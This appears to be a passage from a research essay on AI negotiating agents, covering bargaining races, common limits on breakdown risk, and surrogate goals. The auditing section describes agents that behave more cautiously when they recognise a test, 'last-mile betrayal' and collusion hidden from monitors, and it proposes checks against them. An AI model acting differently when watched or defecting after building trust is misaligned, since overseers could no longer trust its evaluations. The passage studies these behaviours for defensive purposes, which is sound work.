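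A principal whose agent has a $20 disagreement penalty could tell it about an invented outside offer worth $20. The false offer would cancel the penalty, so the agent would go back to bargaining for $50 of the $100 instead of $40. But an agent with a floor on acceptable deals would then turn down a final offer of $15, even though the principal has no other offer.

### What holds principals back

Principals have more reason to keep cautious agents if a breakdown hurts them directly. Suppose that in the example with breakdowns, each failure also costs both principals a further sum that their agents ignore. A cautious agent becomes the better choice against a risk-neutral agent once that sum exceeds about $8.60, and against another cautious agent once it exceeds about $12.10. Above $12.10, both principals therefore choose cautious agents. Between the two figures, each principal prefers the type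 of agent the other doesn't have, so one ends up with a risk-neutral agent and the other with a cautious one.

Principals choose more cautious agents when they lose more from a breakdown. If a breakdown costs each principal an extra $100 and they can pick any exponent, both choose 1/5, and talks fail about 17 percent of the time. Both would gain if they agreed on an even lower exponent. When most of the harm falls on outsiders, such as customers stranded by a strike, principals have little of this reason for caution and may choose agents nearly as bold as if breakdown were harmless.

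Repeated dealing can also be a strong restraint. Suppose both principals start with cautious agents, and each will switch to a risk-neutral agent for good if the other does. A principal that switches openly gains 98 cents in the first negotiation and loses $8.33 in every later one. Switching is profitable only if the chance that each negotiation will be followed by another is below about 11 percent. If the switch is secret and the other side discovers it after one negotiation, the threshold is about 17 percent. Such quick discovery is plausible in this model because the risk-neutral agent's share of a deal jumps from 50 to 59 percent. Two firms that trade every month are almost certain to negotiate again, so they would lose money by switching. Strangers in a large online market might never meet again, so they don't have this reason to keep a cautious agent.

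When strangers bargain, a public record of past behaviour could take the place of repeated dealing. In *An Empirical Analysis of Insistent Bargaining*, Send and Serena (2022) studied millions of eBay negotiations and called sellers insistent if they demanded the same price more than once. Sellers who had been insistent before were more likely to be insistent again, so a buyer who could see a seller's history could predict to some extent whether the seller would hold firm.

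That knowledge can restrain a bold seller when buyers have other sellers to go to, because they can avoid one that is known to be stubborn. The simulated farmers in *Interactive Alignment* (2026) have a similar choice, since each sees the written principles that govern its partner before deciding whether to trade. But a buyer with nowhere else to go may give in sooner to a seller known for holding firm, which gives the seller a reason to stay tough. Two governments in a border dispute are in that position, because neither can choose a different neighbour.

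## Would a limit on every agent stop the race?

A principal that switches to a cautious agent while others keep bold ones usually loses money to them. A common limit would restrict the breakdown risk that every negotiating agent could accept in a given setting, such as a marketplace or an industry. This would remove the disadvantage by making everyone switch together.

The economist Thomas Schelling described the same problem among ice hockey players. His *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) quotes a *Newsweek* report from soon after a stick badly injured the head of Teddy Green, a Boston player. Players still refused to wear helmets, out of vanity, fear of ridicule and a belief that helmets would put them at a disadvantage. One admitted that this was foolish but said he went without because the others did, and that nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory.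 Green's teammate Don Awrey announced that he would wear one whatever anybody said, but Schelling notes that television viewers could see he didn't. According to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), players almost always favour a helmet rule when they vote in secret.

A compulsory helmet slows every player equally, if it slows them at all, and it carries no stigma. Schelling observes that nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet that the league requires. Similarly, a principal that chooses a cautious agent may reveal that it could not withstand a breakdown, but the agent's caution reveals nothing if the law requires it.

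### What a common limit is worth

Rasmusen's model of toughness gives an idea of the possible gain. With toughness levels x and y, talks over a pie of 1 break down with probability (x + y)/12, and the first side gets x/(x + y) of any deal. Its average payoff is therefore

(1 − (x + y)/12) × x/(x + y) = x/(x + y) − x/12.

This is highest when x = √(12y) − y. Rasmusen shows that each side's choice is the best reply to the other's only when both equal 3. Half of all talks then fail, and each side gets 0.25 on average. The calculations below are worked examples, except for results attributed to a source.

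Suppose a rule forbids any toughness above 0.6. Both sides would like to be tougher, so both choose exactly 0.6. Talks then fail 10 percent of the time, and each side averages 0.45. If the rule binds only one side, its rival's best choice is √7.2 − 0.6, or about 2.08, and talks fail 22 percent of the time.

| | B under the limit | B unrestricted |
|---|---|---|
| **A under the limit** | A 0.45, B 0.45 | A 0.17, B 0.60 |
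| **A unrestricted** | A 0.60, B 0.17 | A 0.25, B 0.25 |

Each side does better without the limit whatever the other does. It gets 0.60 instead of 0.45 if the other side is limited, and 0.25 instead of 0.17 if the other side is not. Yet both sides do better when both are limited than when neither is, so this is another prisoner's dilemma. Limiting only one side still prevents more than half of the breakdowns, but the other side gains more than the two sides gain in total, so the limited side ends up worse off than if neither were limited.

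The same pattern holds for every limit below 3. If c is the limit and s = √(c/12), each side averages 0.5 − s² when both obey the limit. When only one obeys, it gets s(1 − s) and its rival gets (1 − s)².

| Limit on toughness | Breakdowns if both obey | Each side's average if both obey | Side that obeys alone | Side that ignores the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 20% | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| 0.6 | 10% | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
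| 0.12 | 2% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

Tightening the limit from 0.6 to 0.12 gives each honest side another 0.04 but raises the reward for cheating from about 0.15 to 0.32. A regulator with weak enforcement powers might therefore do better with a loose limit than a strict one.

### When the race does little damage

The dilemma arises because shares depend only on relative toughness. When both sides become tougher by the same amount, their shares stay the same and only the risk of breakdown changes. Toughness has no other use in the model, such as discouraging baseless threats, so the model leaves out one possible drawback of a limit.

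The result also depends on how the risk of breakdown rises as the sides get tougher. In a variant of Rasmusen's model, the probability of breakdown is (x + y)/12 raised to a power k, which keeps the risk low until the sides become very tough. Without any limit, talks then fail with probability 1/(k + 1). If k is 5, that is about 17 percent, and each side averages 0.42, so even a perfect rule could add only 0.08 to that average.

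Rasmusen also considers breakdowns that only postpone the talks. If each postponement reduces the value of a deal by about 1 percent, the two sides become so tough that about nine rounds in ten fail. But each failure loses so little value that each side still averages about 0.45 without a limit, and a limit of 0.6 would raise this only to just under 0.50. A common limit makes much more sense for breakdowns that are hard to undo, such as a war or a cancelled contract.

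More parties make the race worse, because each party's toughness puts everyone else's share at risk. Rasmusen finds that three unrestricted parties fail to agree 67 percent of the time and ten fail 90 percent of the time. With a limit of 0.6 on each party, those rates would fall to 15 and 50 percent. Ten creditors restructuring a company's debts would then each get 0.05 of the pie on average, five times as much as without the limit.

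### Agents outside the rule

A common limit may not cover every agent. Suppose agents meet at random in a large market, and only some obey the 0.6 limit. An agent that obeys averages 0.45 against others that obey and 0.17 against outsiders, which don't. It does better than it would with no rule once more than about 28 percent of the agents it meets also obey. Schelling calls a group large enough for its members to gain this way a viable coalition, though they may resent the outsiders, who gain even more. In this market, the advantage of staying outside grows from about 0.08 when almost nobody obeys to 0.15 when almost everybody does.

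Some coalitions work only if nearly everyone joins. In Schelling's whaling example, if enough ships hunt without restraint, the restrained ships can't benefit from holding back, however many of them there are. A negotiating agent, by contrast, gains from each restrained agent it meets, whatever the rest of the market does.

The rule could also apply only when both agents are members. Members would still average 0.45 with each other, but a member facing an outsider could match its toughness, and both would then average 0.25. An outsider would get 0.25 against everyone, so it would gain by joining. Schelling lists such arrangements, in which each person's choice depends on the others', among the ways out of a prisoner's dilemma.

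Such a clause works only if agents can recognise members reliably, because an outsider that passed for a member would get 0.60. The clause also leaves talks with outsiders as dangerous as before. A principal that could not survive one breakdown would still need a cautious agent, and outsiders could learn from a public rule how large a threat makes that agent give way.

### Who gets the larger share under a common limit?

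In the toughness game, the two sides split the pie evenly because they are identical. Real parties differ, and a limit on every agent changes which of their differences affect the split.

Suppose two risk-neutral agents follow Zeuthen's procedure, each with a 5 percent cap on the risk of breakdown it will accept. While their demands are far apart, both would accept much more risk without the cap, so the cap makes their acceptable risks equal and Zeuthen's principle cannot determine who concedes. Suppose both then concede by equal amounts until one's acceptable risk falls below the cap. If A opens by demanding 90 percent of the pie and B opens at 60 percent, A ends up with 63 percent. Without the caps, they would have split it evenly. Each principal therefore has a reason to tell its agent to open as high as possible. If both demand everything, the split is even again, but a principal too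 embarrassed to demand that much gets less.

A common cap on the probability of breakdown can also help the side with more to lose, because the cap is the same however much each side would lose. Suppose A's principal would lose half the value of the pie in a breakdown and B's principal would lose nothing. A gets 25 percent of the pie under the Nash solution, but 47 percent with the caps if both sides open at 90 percent.

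A limit written in money would let the side with less to lose hold out longer. Suppose each agent could risk an average loss of at most $1,000 to its own principal. An agent whose principal would lose $100,000 in a breakdown could accept a 1 percent risk of one, while an agent whose principal would lose $10,000 could accept 10 percent.

Under some limits that apply to every agent, the order of offers almost entirely determines how the pie is split. In the alternating-offers model with a 1 percent chance of breakdown after each refusal, an agent with a 5 percent cap on its total risk got 4.8 percent of the pie when its counterpart moved first. It still gets only 4.8 percent if the counterpart has the same cap, because each side can refuse five times and the agent that receives the first offer runs out of refusals first. With no caps, the first mover would get only half a percentage point more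 than the second.

If the agent could refuse six times and its counterpart only five, the agent would get 94 percent of the pie. Because one extra refusal can make such a large difference, both sides have a strong reason to cheat by a small amount, such as by disguising a refusal as a request for clarification. Small cheating is also the hardest kind to detect.

When neither side can threaten a breakdown, the split may depend instead on how much each side loses by waiting. If the two sides take turns making offers in quick succession, and each week of delay reduces the pie's value by 2 percent for A's principal but only 1 percent for B's, A gets a third, the same share a square-root agent gets against a risk-neutral counterpart. A small supplier that needs cash by Friday could lose as much under the rule as it would have lost from fear of breakdown.

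Principals could also spend money on better alternatives to a deal. A seller with a real offer of $40 from someone else should refuse $30, but whoever writes the rule must decide whether that refusal counts as a breakdown. If it does, the seller's agent may have to accept a deal that leaves the seller worse off, but if it doesn't, sellers have a reason to invent offers.

A principal could also get around the rule by committing to a minimum price. For example, it could sign a contract with a third party that requires the principal to pay $100 if it sells for less than $60. Any lower price would then be worse for the principal than no deal. The floor that protects a capped agent from ruinous agreements would stop it from conceding below $60, so the agent would be as tough as before without breaking the limit.

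### Limiting outcomes

The simplest rule to write would limit the share of an agent's negotiations that end in breakdown, and a marketplace already has the data to check it. But some negotiations should fail because no deal would benefit both sides, and an agent that must avoid failures may accept bad deals or turn away difficult customers.

An agent could also improve its record with easy negotiations. One that fails in 15 of 100 difficult disputes meets a 5 percent limit if it also handles 200 routine orders without a failure. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report prepared for Australia's industry department, warns of a related tactic called last-mile betrayal. An agent builds trust over many interactions and then defects when the stakes are highest, so its record would look excellent until it defected.

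Failure counts can also lead a marketplace to suspend both agents, including the one that followed the rule. In the toughness game with a limit on one side, talks fail 22 percent of the time, but the agent that obeys the limit contributes only 5 percentage points of that risk.

When a principal negotiates rarely, its agent's observed breakdown rate depends mostly on chance. In 20 negotiations a year, an agent with a true breakdown rate of 10 percent has a 12 percent chance of no breakdowns, and one with a true rate of 5 percent has a 26 percent chance of two or more. Telling the two rates apart reliably would take roughly 150 to 200 negotiations. An outcome limit could work for an online shop, but governments negotiate at the brink of war too rarely for it to work for them.

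### Limiting actions that create risk

A rule could instead ban or delay particular moves, such as final offers with very short deadlines, or require a day's notice before an agent leaves the talks. An auditor can find such moves in a transcript without estimating probabilities. For example, a marketplace could automatically detect last-minute offers like those GPT-5.1 made in the experiment by Erdogan and colleagues, and allow two more messages.

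Reid and colleagues suggest several controls of this kind against bad-faith bargaining. Contracts or platform terms could define acceptable conduct, and agents could need a person's approval for any irreversible or high-value commitment. Cancellation periods would give principals time to undo a deal won by deception, and counterparties could consult a record of each agent's past behaviour. For that record to work, each agent would need a lasting identity, because one with a bad reputation could otherwise return under a new name.

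They also propose tools such as smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically, so that agents can make promises others can rely on. The same tools could make threats believable, since an agent that can bind itself to deliver goods can probably also bind itself to cancel an order unless it gets a discount. A common limit would have to allow binding promises and forbid binding threats, although a clever drafter can often reword one as the other.

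Rules that limit moves also favour different parties from rules that limit risk. Rasmusen gives an example in which one side is better at being tough without wrecking the deal. With no rule, that side gets 80 percent of any agreement, but 72 percent of talks fail. The table adds two rules, each of which reduces the failure rate to about 10 percent.

| Rule | Skilled side's average | Other side's average |
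|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Each side may add the same amount of risk | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Each side may be equally tough | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Both sides gain from either rule, but they would disagree strongly about which to adopt. The skilled side would ask for a limit on risk, since it can make larger demands before reaching that limit. The other side would ask for a limit on toughness, which in practice means a limit on visible moves.

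### Limiting trained dispositions

A rule could also require developers to train every negotiating model to hold a certain attitude to breakdown. This would cover harmful moves that nobody thought to ban, and the model would keep the attitude wherever it was used. But models trained to be cautious in gambles have not reliably been cautious in other decisions, so a developer might follow the prescribed training and still produce a bold negotiator. Principals could also weaken the attitude by giving the model private instructions or false information about their alternatives to a deal.

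An auditor would therefore have to test how the finished agent behaves. Reid and colleagues propose joint testing, in which organisations bring their agents into a shared environment that resembles the real one. Without one, an organisation can simulate plausible counterparts, including copies of its own agent, but this gives weaker evidence because it depends on guesses about how other agents work.

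The many re-runs in Anthropic's book-trading experiment show that repeated simulation is practical. An auditor could use the same method to find out whether a model's high breakdown rate came from its training or from its principal's prompt.

The experiment also points to a difficulty in auditing negotiators. After a five-minute chat, the agents ranked pairs of books in the same order as their principals 61 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Anthropic considered this surprisingly good for so short a chat, but found that the market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about the people they represented. A negotiator may similarly misjudge how much a breakdown would harm its principal, so an auditor who sees it take a large risk would have to find out whether it was too bold or just misinformed.

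Agents that recognise a test create a more serious problem. Suppose an agent causes breakdowns in 2 percent of negotiations when it recognises a test and in 15 percent otherwise. If it recognises 80 percent of tests, the auditor will measure a breakdown rate of 4.6 percent and certify the agent under a 5 percent limit.

Reid and colleagues recommend a check against collusion that could also be used for this. The auditor repeats a test but tells the agent different things about its situation, for example that it is being evaluated, that it is in real use, or that nobody is monitoring it. A change in behaviour is a warning sign. But an agent may ignore these statements and rely on other clues, such as an implausibly simple product or a counterpart that never makes spelling mistakes, so auditors could also examine a random sample of real negotiations. They should not train agents directly against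 what the monitoring finds. Reid and colleagues warn, again about collusion, that this encourages agents to coordinate in ways that are harder to see.

### Whose estimate of the risk counts?

A 5 percent cap on the risk of breakdown is enforceable only if the rule determines whose estimate counts. An agent might refuse an offer after estimating the risk at 4 percent, while its counterpart estimates it at 12 percent. If the talks then succeed, nobody learns which estimate was right.

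The easiest answer is to let each developer use its own model of the risk, as bank regulators have done with banks. Since the 1990s, international rules have allowed large banks to use internal models to calculate how much capital they need against trading losses, and since the mid-2000s, against losses on loans. Capital is funding that absorbs losses before depositors or other creditors lose money. A bank that estimates a lower risk needs less capital, so it has a reason to choose an optimistic model.

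Many banks seem to have understated their risk. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) found that banks systematically understated the risk of German loans, especially banks with more to gain from doing so. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) found the same for trading in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*. When a bank's capital fell, its losses exceeded its own reported risk levels more often in the following quarter. In early 2012, JPMorgan Chase adopted a new model that roughly halved the reported risk of the office behind the "London Whale" trades, which lost about $6 billion that year.

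Banks' risk models can also differ when the banks build them honestly. In 2013, the Basel Committee, which sets the international banking rules, compared how 32 large banks assessed the same borrowers. The differences were large enough to move some banks' capital ratios by up to 2 percentage points from a 10 percent benchmark.

The committee kept internal models but added checks. One compares a trading model's estimates with the bank's actual daily losses, which should exceed the estimate on about 1 day in 100, or 2 or 3 days in 250 trading days. Extra requirements begin at 5 days, and at 10 the regulator presumes that the model is faulty. A second check, agreed in 2017, stops internal models from reducing a bank's total risk figure below 72.5 percent of what a standard formula gives.

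A similar floor could apply to negotiators. If a public reference model put the risk of a refusal at 8 percent, a developer could not claim less than 5.8 percent, so a 5 percent cap would forbid the refusal. Developers would then have a reason to train agents to find refusals whose risk the reference model underestimates. Comparing forecasts with results would also be much harder than in trading, where banks get a new result every day. Some agents will face a dangerous dispute only once, and when talks succeed, it is hard to tell how close they came to failing.

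Experience with banks therefore favours limits on visible actions wherever those are enough. If a regulator must limit the probability of breakdown, it should not rely on the agent's own estimate. A bank's model is least trustworthy when the bank is short of capital, and similarly, a principal has the most to gain from an agent that underestimates the danger when the negotiation is difficult.

### Who could enforce a limit, and does any rule set one?

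None of the rules, proposals and standards for AI agents described below sets a limit on breakdown risk. They deal mainly with payments, authority, disclosure and liability. General agreements on AI safety do not set one either, because a promise to test models for dangerous abilities does not restrict how hard an agent may bargain.

Marketplaces are the most practical place to start because they can bind both sides through their terms of use, see every message sent through them and suspend an agent that breaks the rules. Reid and colleagues doubt that voluntary restraint can protect a resource that many agents share, because agents that hold back lose out to those that do not. They note that such resources have survived under monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that increase with repeated violations. A marketplace could apply all three to final offers or walkouts. But it may earn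 a fee on each completed deal, which gives it a reason to push agents into agreements that their principals should refuse. Agents could also move a conversation to a channel the marketplace cannot see.

According to International Business Times' *AI Agents Are Buying Things Online* (2026), an industry body with 40 members governs a payment standard for agents that spend money, while the US government has issued no rules of its own. A payment standard could carry proof that an agent follows a common limit, which would help members recognise each other. But a spending limit doesn't prevent breakdown, because an agent told to spend no more than $100 can still walk away from a deal at $90.

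A few developers supply the models behind many agents, so a limit trained into those models would reach a large part of the market. According to 凤凰网, citing the *Financial Times*, Anthropic has been studying "negotiation norms" for models that deal with each other. It has reportedly asked law firms how lawyers balance a client's interests against a fair result. It is also considering how often an agent should consult its user and how suspicious it should be of an AI counterpart, and has explored having users sign a document setting out the agent's task and rules. Anthropic declined to comment. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) describes the problem as how a machine can be loyal to its client without disregarding the other side's interests.

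Norms like these could become a common limit if other developers adopted them. A developer that adopted them alone would be like the helmeted player, and customers who wanted a tougher agent could use a rival's model or an open-weight model they had modified themselves. An agreement among developers on how hard agents may bargain might also raise competition concerns, especially if most of their customers were on the same side of the market. Schelling points out that a group that succeeds in disciplining its members may be conspiring to organise a monopoly.

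Regulators could bind both developers and marketplaces. Kommersant reports that Russia's economy ministry has proposed an experimental legal regime for deals concluded by AI agents. According to Vesti, a Russian e-commerce association asked the prime minister in a letter on December 1, 2026, for rules on how agents conclude and carry out deals, the limits of their authority and who is liable. It also wants agents to disclose any commercial interest in what they recommend. In the United States, PYMNTS's *Sen. Mark Warner Plans Bill to Regulate AI Agents* (2026) relays a report that the senator is preparing legislation to govern AI agents.

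Rules on authority and liability could still affect breakdowns indirectly. If a principal had to compensate customers stranded by a failed negotiation, it would have a reason to choose a more cautious agent, and no regulator would have to measure probabilities. But liability does little when the principal can't pay for the harm, or when no court has power over both sides.

Governments that use agents in disputes with each other would need a treaty to limit them. Inspectors could examine a model and its training, but a government could change the agent's instructions in seconds once a crisis began. Each side would also have to reveal how much risk its negotiator accepts, which the other side would want to know in a crisis. A treaty could instead restrict visible actions, such as automated ultimatums or orders to move forces without a human decision. Schelling remarks that reliable checks for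 weapons could help even if a ban were impossible, because people may arm themselves only when they believe others are armed. Two governments that could verify each other's agents might likewise choose cautious ones without a fixed limit, if neither could replace its agent unnoticed.

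## Can the harm of breakdown be reduced without giving up share?

A shared limit needs someone to enforce it, and a principal that makes only its own agent cautious usually gets a smaller share. Another approach is to let the agent make the same demands and refuse the same offers, but make the result of a refusal less destructive. The dollar calculations below are worked examples, not published results.

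### Aiming threats at something harmless

A designer can give an agent a surrogate goal, so that counterparts aim their threats at something the principal does not care about. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016 in unpublished work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, according to the research group's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann named it in the first published account, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017). His example was an agent that badly wants to prevent the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across, which nobody would make except to threaten the agent.

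*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* uses a simpler case. Alice wants Bob to leave a local market, and she threatens to spend $100 on hostile advertising about his business if he stays. A surrogate goal changes this threat in four steps:

1. Bob gives his agent the goal of preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money. The agent must care about this exactly as much as it cares about $100 of hostile advertising.
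2. Alice learns about the goal and believes that the agent really has it.
3. She threatens to burn $100 instead of buying the advertisements. Carrying out the threat would cost her the same, and it is just as likely to work.
4. If the agent gives in, Bob leaves the market, as he would have before. If it refuses and Alice burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

Suppose leaving the market would cost Bob $400 and bring Alice $400, and the advertisements would cost Bob $1,000. The table compares an ordinary agent, which gives in to 70 percent of such threats, with a breakdown-averse agent, which gives in to 95 percent.

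| Bob's agent | Bob's average loss | Alice's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $580 | $250 |
| Breakdown-averse | $430 | $375 |
| Ordinary, with a surrogate goal | $280 | $250 |

Both changes help Bob, but breakdown aversion also makes threatening him more profitable. The surrogate goal leaves Alice's gain unchanged, so she has no reason to resist it. But she can still extort concessions, and Baumann says this part of the problem needs a separate solution.

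### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer developed a more general version of the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022). A safe Pareto improvement changes the game that agents play when they bargain, so that every principal is certain to do at least as well as in the original game, however the agents would have played it.

In their main example, two countries both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert or yield it, and whether to raise an army. An unarmed country is open to invasion, so both commissions will arm, and if both also demand the desert, the result is a devastating war.

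The two parliaments can change their commissions' instructions, forbidding them to raise an army and telling them to treat a clash between unarmed demands as if it were war. The commissions then face the same choice as before and value each result the same way. If one would have yielded to an armed demand, it should now yield to an unarmed one. If both would have insisted, the countries end up in a harmless dispute instead of a war. Each instruction applies only if the other parliament has given a matching one, because otherwise a country could profit by secretly arming.

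Neither parliament has to agree on a fair division or predict who will yield. Both assume that the commissions never choose an option when another is better whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is more demanding. Human commissioners who knew that no war could follow might insist more often, whatever their instructions said. An AI agent might follow its instructions more faithfully, but a designer would have to check this.

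Breakdown aversion works by changing who concedes, so it is not a safe Pareto improvement. If the other side would have given way at the last moment, an agent that concedes first leaves its principal worse off. By contrast, the Center on Long-Term Risk points out in its 2026 research agenda that surrogate goals and similar schemes keep each side's demands the same. They therefore avoid both the higher demands that cause conflict and the lower ones that invite exploitation.

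### Can a language model treat a harmless threat as a real one?

Oesterheld, Maxime Riché, Filip Sondej, Jesse Clifton and Vincent Conitzer tested this in *Implementing surrogate goals* (April 2026). They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4, each with an ordinary threat and a surrogate threat that would cost the threatener the same to carry out. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The ordinary threat is to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, and the surrogate threat is to burn the money that spreading them would have cost.

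The researchers compared four methods:

- A simple prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trained the model to answer surrogate threats with the responses it would give to ordinary ones.
- Three-step scaffolding, a program that calls the model several times, first asked whether a message contained a surrogate threat. If it did, the model translated it into the matching ordinary threat. A fresh copy of the model then answered the translation without seeing the original.
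- The last method added fine-tuning to the translation step.

The fresh copy matters because a model that knows a threat is harmless may be less inclined to give in.

To measure success, the researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario and estimated how often the model gave in. For each scenario, they compared its rate for surrogate threats after the change with its rate for ordinary threats before it. They then squared the differences and averaged them. A result of 0.001 would mean a typical gap of about 3 percentage points. Two identical models would differ by chance in 20 samples, so they subtracted the amount expected from chance.

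Across the models tested, fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, three-step scaffolding was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. Scaffolding failed only with GPT-3.5, which often refused to translate threats and gave usable results in just 55 of the 101 scenarios.

The researchers also checked for side effects in 1,216 further scenarios, where the model could stop money from burning but nobody had made a threat. A good method should leave the model's choices there unchanged. Scaffolding shifted them by at most 1 to 5 percent, depending on the model. The simple prompt shifted them by a little over 5 percent when the model could reason step by step and by more than 10 percent when it could not. Fine-tuning shifted them by about 9 percent. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus much worse at standard tests of ability, apparently because it refused more questions,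 while GPT-4's performance was unaffected.

The fine-tuned model was GPT-3.5, trained in April 2024, so these results show that the method is feasible but not how current models behave. The researchers wrote all the threats, so no counterpart had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal or which threat to make. Bob's protection depends on both decisions. The researchers suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat, which would be a more direct test.

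### Would each side choose to take part?

A scheme can leave everyone better off and still fail because each side fears that joining will weaken its position. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies when that fear is unfounded. In its model, each principal submits a program that can read the other's before acting. A renegotiation program first bargains as its principal originally wanted. If the result is a failure that both sides could improve on, and the other program also renegotiates, the two look for a fallback that both accept.

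In one example, two AI assistants, A and B, are arranging a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to A and 1 to B, the second is worth 1 to A and 3 to B, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different slots, there is no meeting and both get 0. With a fallback to the third slot, each would get 1 instead, and both could still demand their favourite slot first.

The two sides could still disagree about the fallback, which would recreate the original problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program name a whole set of acceptable fallbacks, which can depend on the other program's set. They prove that, under certain assumptions, each side loses nothing by including enough fallbacks to guarantee both sides a minimum payoff. That minimum is the least a side could get from any efficient deal, meaning a deal that can't be made better for one side without hurting the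 other. In the meeting example it is 1, the payoff each side gets from the other's favourite slot.

The guarantee is weaker when the parties are dividing money, because the worst efficient deal for a side gives it nothing, so the minimum is zero. Suppose two firms are dividing $10,000, and a breakdown would lead to a lawsuit costing each of them $8,000. The fallback saves each firm the $8,000 but does not guarantee it any of the $10,000. If breakdown meant only a lost sale, the guarantee would add nothing.

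A more generous fallback would change the bargaining. If a clash of demands always led to an even split, a firm offered $4,000 would refuse it and collect $5,000. A fallback doesn't create this incentive to refuse if it gives the other side no more than it would have received by surrendering fully.

The proof assumes that each side knows the other's payoffs, can read the other's program exactly and chooses its own program independently. It also assumes that each side believes the other won't punish it for offering a fallback. The Center on Long-Term Risk has since acknowledged a flaw in the published method, which offers the fallback even to a counterpart that responds by bargaining harder, so the counterpart has little to lose by doing so. Making the offer conditional appears to solve this, but the group has not yet confirmed this formally.

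### Bolder bargaining when breakdown is harmless

Principals may also take more risks if they know a breakdown will do less damage, just as insured drivers may take less care. Rasmusen's model of toughness shows how much this could matter. Suppose two principals are bargaining over $100, a breakdown costs each of them a further $100, and each chooses how bold their agent is. As calculated earlier, they choose very cautious agents, talks fail about 17 percent of the time, and each principal averages $25.

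If a new scheme removes the extra $100 loss, both principals switch to risk-neutral agents. Talks then fail half the time, and each principal still averages $25. If both had kept their cautious agents, each would have averaged about $41.67. In this model the average doesn't depend on the size of the extra loss, so the principals' bolder choices cancel their whole benefit from the scheme. Outsiders who would have suffered from the breakdowns still gain.

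The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two conditions that might prevent this. The first requires an agent to make the same demands whether or not its counterpart joins the scheme. The second, which is stricter, requires the agent to make the demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the counterpart would not join. An agent that demands 60 percent from everyone meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50 percent without the scheme to fall back on. Researchers have not settled which condition is necessary.

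It may help if the principal adds the surrogate goal first and then lets the agent decide how hard to bargain. An agent that already has a surrogate goal treats the harmless outcome as a real loss, so it has no reason to become bolder. In the example, such an agent would choose the cautious attitude if allowed to.

### When the counterpart threatens the real thing

A surrogate goal gives no protection unless the counterpart believes the agent has it. Baumann notes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that people usually infer an agent's values from its behaviour. But a well-designed agent with a surrogate goal of preventing money from being burned acts on that goal only when someone threatens to burn money, so until then its behaviour gives no evidence of the goal. The designer could provide evidence by having the agent spend a little of the principal's money on preventing such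 burning, or by letting counterparts inspect the agent. Scaffolding might be partly easier to inspect than a trained attitude, because ordinary code controls the order of the steps, but the model still detects and translates the threats.

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses promises that observers can check afterwards, so nobody needs to look inside an agent. In its example, two countries claim a newly navigable sea passage, either by announcement or by sending a navy. Each country gets 2 if both make announcements and loses 10 if both send navies. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

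The countries instead promise to carry out a particular lottery for each pair of choices, then write their choices on paper and reveal them together. Every payoff becomes 0.6 times the old one plus 2, so the two games have the same structure and the countries should make the same choices as before. If both write "navy", the lottery still gives a 50% chance of a real naval clash, but otherwise they share control, so each country's average loss falls from 10 to 4. Anyone can see whether the countries keep their promises, so a contract or concern for reputation could hold them to it.

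Even a counterpart that believes in the surrogate goal may ignore it. If Bob's agent cares equally about both threats, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless one. The agent could give in slightly more readily to surrogate threats, which sacrifices little if Bob knows how much Alice would lose by carrying out each threat. Often he won't know this. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this problem for threateners who know better than their targets what they would lose.

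Suppose Alice owns a newspaper and can run the $100 of advertisements for only $70. She will threaten to run them unless Bob's agent gives in just as readily to a threat to burn $70. If Bob changes his agent to do this, every other threatener can also use the cheaper threat. His agent would then have to refuse a $400 demand more than 85 percent of the time, instead of 80 percent, to make it unprofitable. Bob has to choose between deflecting more threats and keeping his bargaining position.

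If Alice ignores the surrogate goal, Bob is no worse off than he was without it, provided his agent still responds to real threats as it did before. He could then end up worse off if his agent refuses real threats more often to steer counterparts towards the surrogate.

### Breakdowns that no surrogate can replace

Some breakdowns have no harmless substitute. A supplier that leaves for a better customer isn't trying to hurt anyone, and it would gain nothing by burning money instead. *Implementing surrogate goals* also describes a case where an ordinary threat affects a third player but its simple surrogate does not, which makes it unclear how the agent should respond.

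War is a difficult case because fighting can win territory as well as punish a refusal. DiGiovanni and colleagues mention replacing a war with a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. The two sides would have to agree on those odds, and the side that lost the lottery would still have an army and a reason to fight for the territory.

A surrogate goal also cannot prevent accidents. A commander may mistake an exercise for an attack, or a software fault may cancel an order while the parties are still talking. Nobody chose these events as threats, so nobody can redirect them toward the surrogate goal. Brinkmanship poses partly the same problem, because its danger comes from events that neither side fully controls.

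Breakdown aversion is still useful in these cases, and the earlier break-even calculation shows when it is worth the share it gives up. Suppose the tough agent in that calculation and the softer one, which gets 0.4 of the pie but fails less often, both use a scheme that limits the harm from some of their breakdowns to the lost deal.

| Breakdowns the scheme makes harmless | Damage at which the softer agent becomes better, in pies |
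|---|---|
| None | 0.73 |
| Half | 1.45 |
| 90% | 7.25 |
| All | Never |

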